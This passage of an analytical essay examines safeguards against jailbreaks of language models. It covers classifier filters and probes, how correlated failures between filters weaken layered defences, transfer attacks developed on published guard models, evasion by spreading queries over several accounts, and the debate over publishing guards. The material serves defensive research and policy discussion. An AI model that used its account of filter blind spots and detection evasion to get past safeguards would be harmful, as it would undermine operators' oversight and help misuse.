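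A separate test in the system card used attackers that adapted to the model's answers over several turns. OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it withstood all n attempts. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too. This is stronger evidence of robustness than the results on fixed prompts, because the attackers could respond to Astra itself.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They paired a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that judged only the prompts the probe was uncertain about. The pair made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. The tests used fixed collections of prompts, including known jailbreaks, and checked requests but not answers.

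Ordinary changes in traffic also made the probes less accurate. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over a long text can dilute a short harmful passage. Using the highest token score instead of a weighted average improved the results. The research informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks".

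The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacks developers' systems directly. In December 2025, it reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though this had become harder in some cases. A jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time to find on one model as on another released six months earlier.

### Layers that miss the same attacks

A second filter helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. Suppose two filters each miss 10 percent of attacks, and an attack has to get past both. If the filters fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of attacks get past both. If they fail on exactly the same inputs, 10 percent do, the same as with one filter.

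Most real pairs lie somewhere in between. If p is the miss rate of each filter and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and a modest correlation of ρ = 0.3, 3.7 percent of attacks get through, almost four times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

Filters are likely to share some weaknesses if they are made from the same base model or trained on the same examples. Both filters in Anthropic's 2025 prototype were fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded, and were trained on data based on the same constitution. If the constitution didn't cover a type of request, neither filter would have had examples of it.

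Surrogates make shared weaknesses more dangerous. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible attacks exploit a weakness two filters share, and both filters catch the other 900. An attacker who picks at random gets through 10 percent of the time, but one whose surrogate has the same weakness can identify the 100 in advance and get through every time. The filters' miss rate on an ordinary test set is still 10 percent, so it doesn't reflect this added risk.

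Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of adding layers of defence on a sample of prompts from the prototype's bounty programme. These prompts succeeded about 16 percent of the time on a model without safety training and 14 percent of the time on one trained to refuse. An input filter reduced this to 2 percent, and adding an output filter reduced it to 0.5 percent. The output filter therefore stopped about three-quarters of the remaining successful attacks, so the two filters did not fail on exactly the same prompts. Determining whether they failed independently would require the output filter's miss rate on the whole sample.

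Cunningham and colleagues measured the correlation between classifiers' scores on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attacks. The scores of the probe and an external filter were less correlated than those of two external filters, although all three had learned from similar data. Combining the probe with the Haiku filter also stopped more attacks than combining two external filters, and used less compute. So how a classifier obtains its evidence seems to matter, as well as its training data. The results may somewhat overstate how well the combinations work, because the researchers chose the weights that performed best on the test data. The comparison also covers only recorded attacks, and the correlation could be higher on attacks selected with a surrogate.

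The multiplication rule does not apply to every arrangement of two filters. In Anthropic's 2026 design, an exchange that the probe scores low never reaches the second filter, so an attack only has to fool the probe. If the first stage fails to pass on 2 percent of attacks and the second misses 10 percent of the rest, the cascade misses 2 + 9.8, or 11.8 percent, of attacks. The operator can keep the first figure small by passing on a generous share of traffic, about 5.5 percent in Anthropic's case. Such a cascade mainly saves computation. Its extra robustness comes from combining the two scores for exchanges that reach the second stage.

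Success is also correlated across questions, because an attack that works on one question often works on similar ones. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the value of partial protection with a project of N steps, in which an attacker has a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each step. For ten independent steps, the chance of ten detailed answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent, but it would be 60 percent if success on the first step guaranteed success on the rest. They acknowledge that independence is a simplifying assumption, and a universal jailbreak would violate it.

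### Updates and suspended accounts

An operator can repair a deployed filter after somebody breaks it, but copies of a published guard on other people's computers stay unchanged. Sharma and colleagues can add a category to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain. OpenAI checks that jailbreaks from earlier tests no longer work and runs a rapid-response programme around the clock. In the talk *Safeguards in 2025+*, a speaker from UK AISI says it will probably be "too hard to prevent jailbreaks forever" and considers quick repair more tractable.

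A repair can stop a known transferred attack, but the operator has to learn of the attack first. The filter doesn't flag an attack that fools it, so the operator depends on later searches of the traffic, bounty programmes or reports from outsiders. The attacker still has the surrogate model after the repair and can use it to look for another weakness. How long that takes depends on whether the repair covers a whole class of attacks or only the reported wording.

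Suspending accounts works against people who trigger the filter repeatedly. Anthropic suggests investigating such users, and OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers high-risk. Such measures matter for automated attacks on the live system. In February 2026, UK AISI reported an automated attack that succeeded against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5, and advised developers to look for suspicious patterns across traffic instead of judging each exchange alone.

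A transferred attack may leave no such pattern. If a third of an attacker's transferred inputs work, and each succeeds or fails independently, the filter will block two on average before the first success, and plenty of innocent users trigger a filter twice. If only one in 1,000 works, the attacker would leave about as clear a trail as someone experimenting on the live system. The operator also has further chances to detect the attacker after the first success, because a dangerous project usually requires many answers. An attacker who spreads the questions over several accounts reduces those chances, unless the operator can link the accounts.

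### The dispute over publishing guard models

Publishing a guard model lets outsiders check it and gives attackers a surrogate. Researchers have evidence for both effects but disagree about which matters more.

The case for openness rests on faults that outsiders have found. Because Bassani and Sanchez could run Granite Guardian themselves, they discovered that it had apparently learned the wording of a published jailbreak. McKenzie and colleagues compared several open guards and were surprised that Gemma 2, a general language model, did better than any of them when given a short prompt containing examples. An operator who trusted the developers' own scores might have chosen a worse filter. McKenzie and colleagues then released their layered defence so that other researchers could build on it.

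Critics of openness can point to the attacks that Nahin and colleagues built on a public base model, and to the 33 percent success rate in *STACK*. Developers withhold information because of the same concern. Sharma and colleagues, for example, left out some details of their method to protect the system. McKenzie and colleagues take a middle position. They publish research defences but tell companies to keep production filters away from public models.

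The disagreement is partly about how closely published guards resemble deployed filters. The closer the resemblance, the more outsiders can learn about the deployed filter by testing the published guard, but attacks on the guard will probably transfer better too. If the two are nearly identical, attackers have something close to white-box access to the deployed filter. A company that publishes a different guard to reduce this risk can't get the full benefit of outside testing.

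Private testing avoids some of this trade-off because testers can examine the deployed filter without giving everyone a surrogate. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a speaker from UK AISI describes working with OpenAI and Anthropic to find, report and fix attacks. But the developer usually chooses who gets access, and readers may have to rely on a summary of the results.

Public reporting programmes would involve more people. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI hope such programmes will encourage responsible disclosure, but warn that sorting through the reports could be a lot of work. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers often have no way to report a jailbreak. It also calls for developers to tell policymakers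 and the public that a jailbreak exists once it is safe to do so. This would reveal the failure without publishing the filter or the attack.

Measuring how often attacks developed on public guards also work on commercial filters would help settle how much risk publication adds. McKenzie and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that they had begun testing variants of their attack on production systems such as Claude 4 Opus and would share further findings after giving the companies time to respond.
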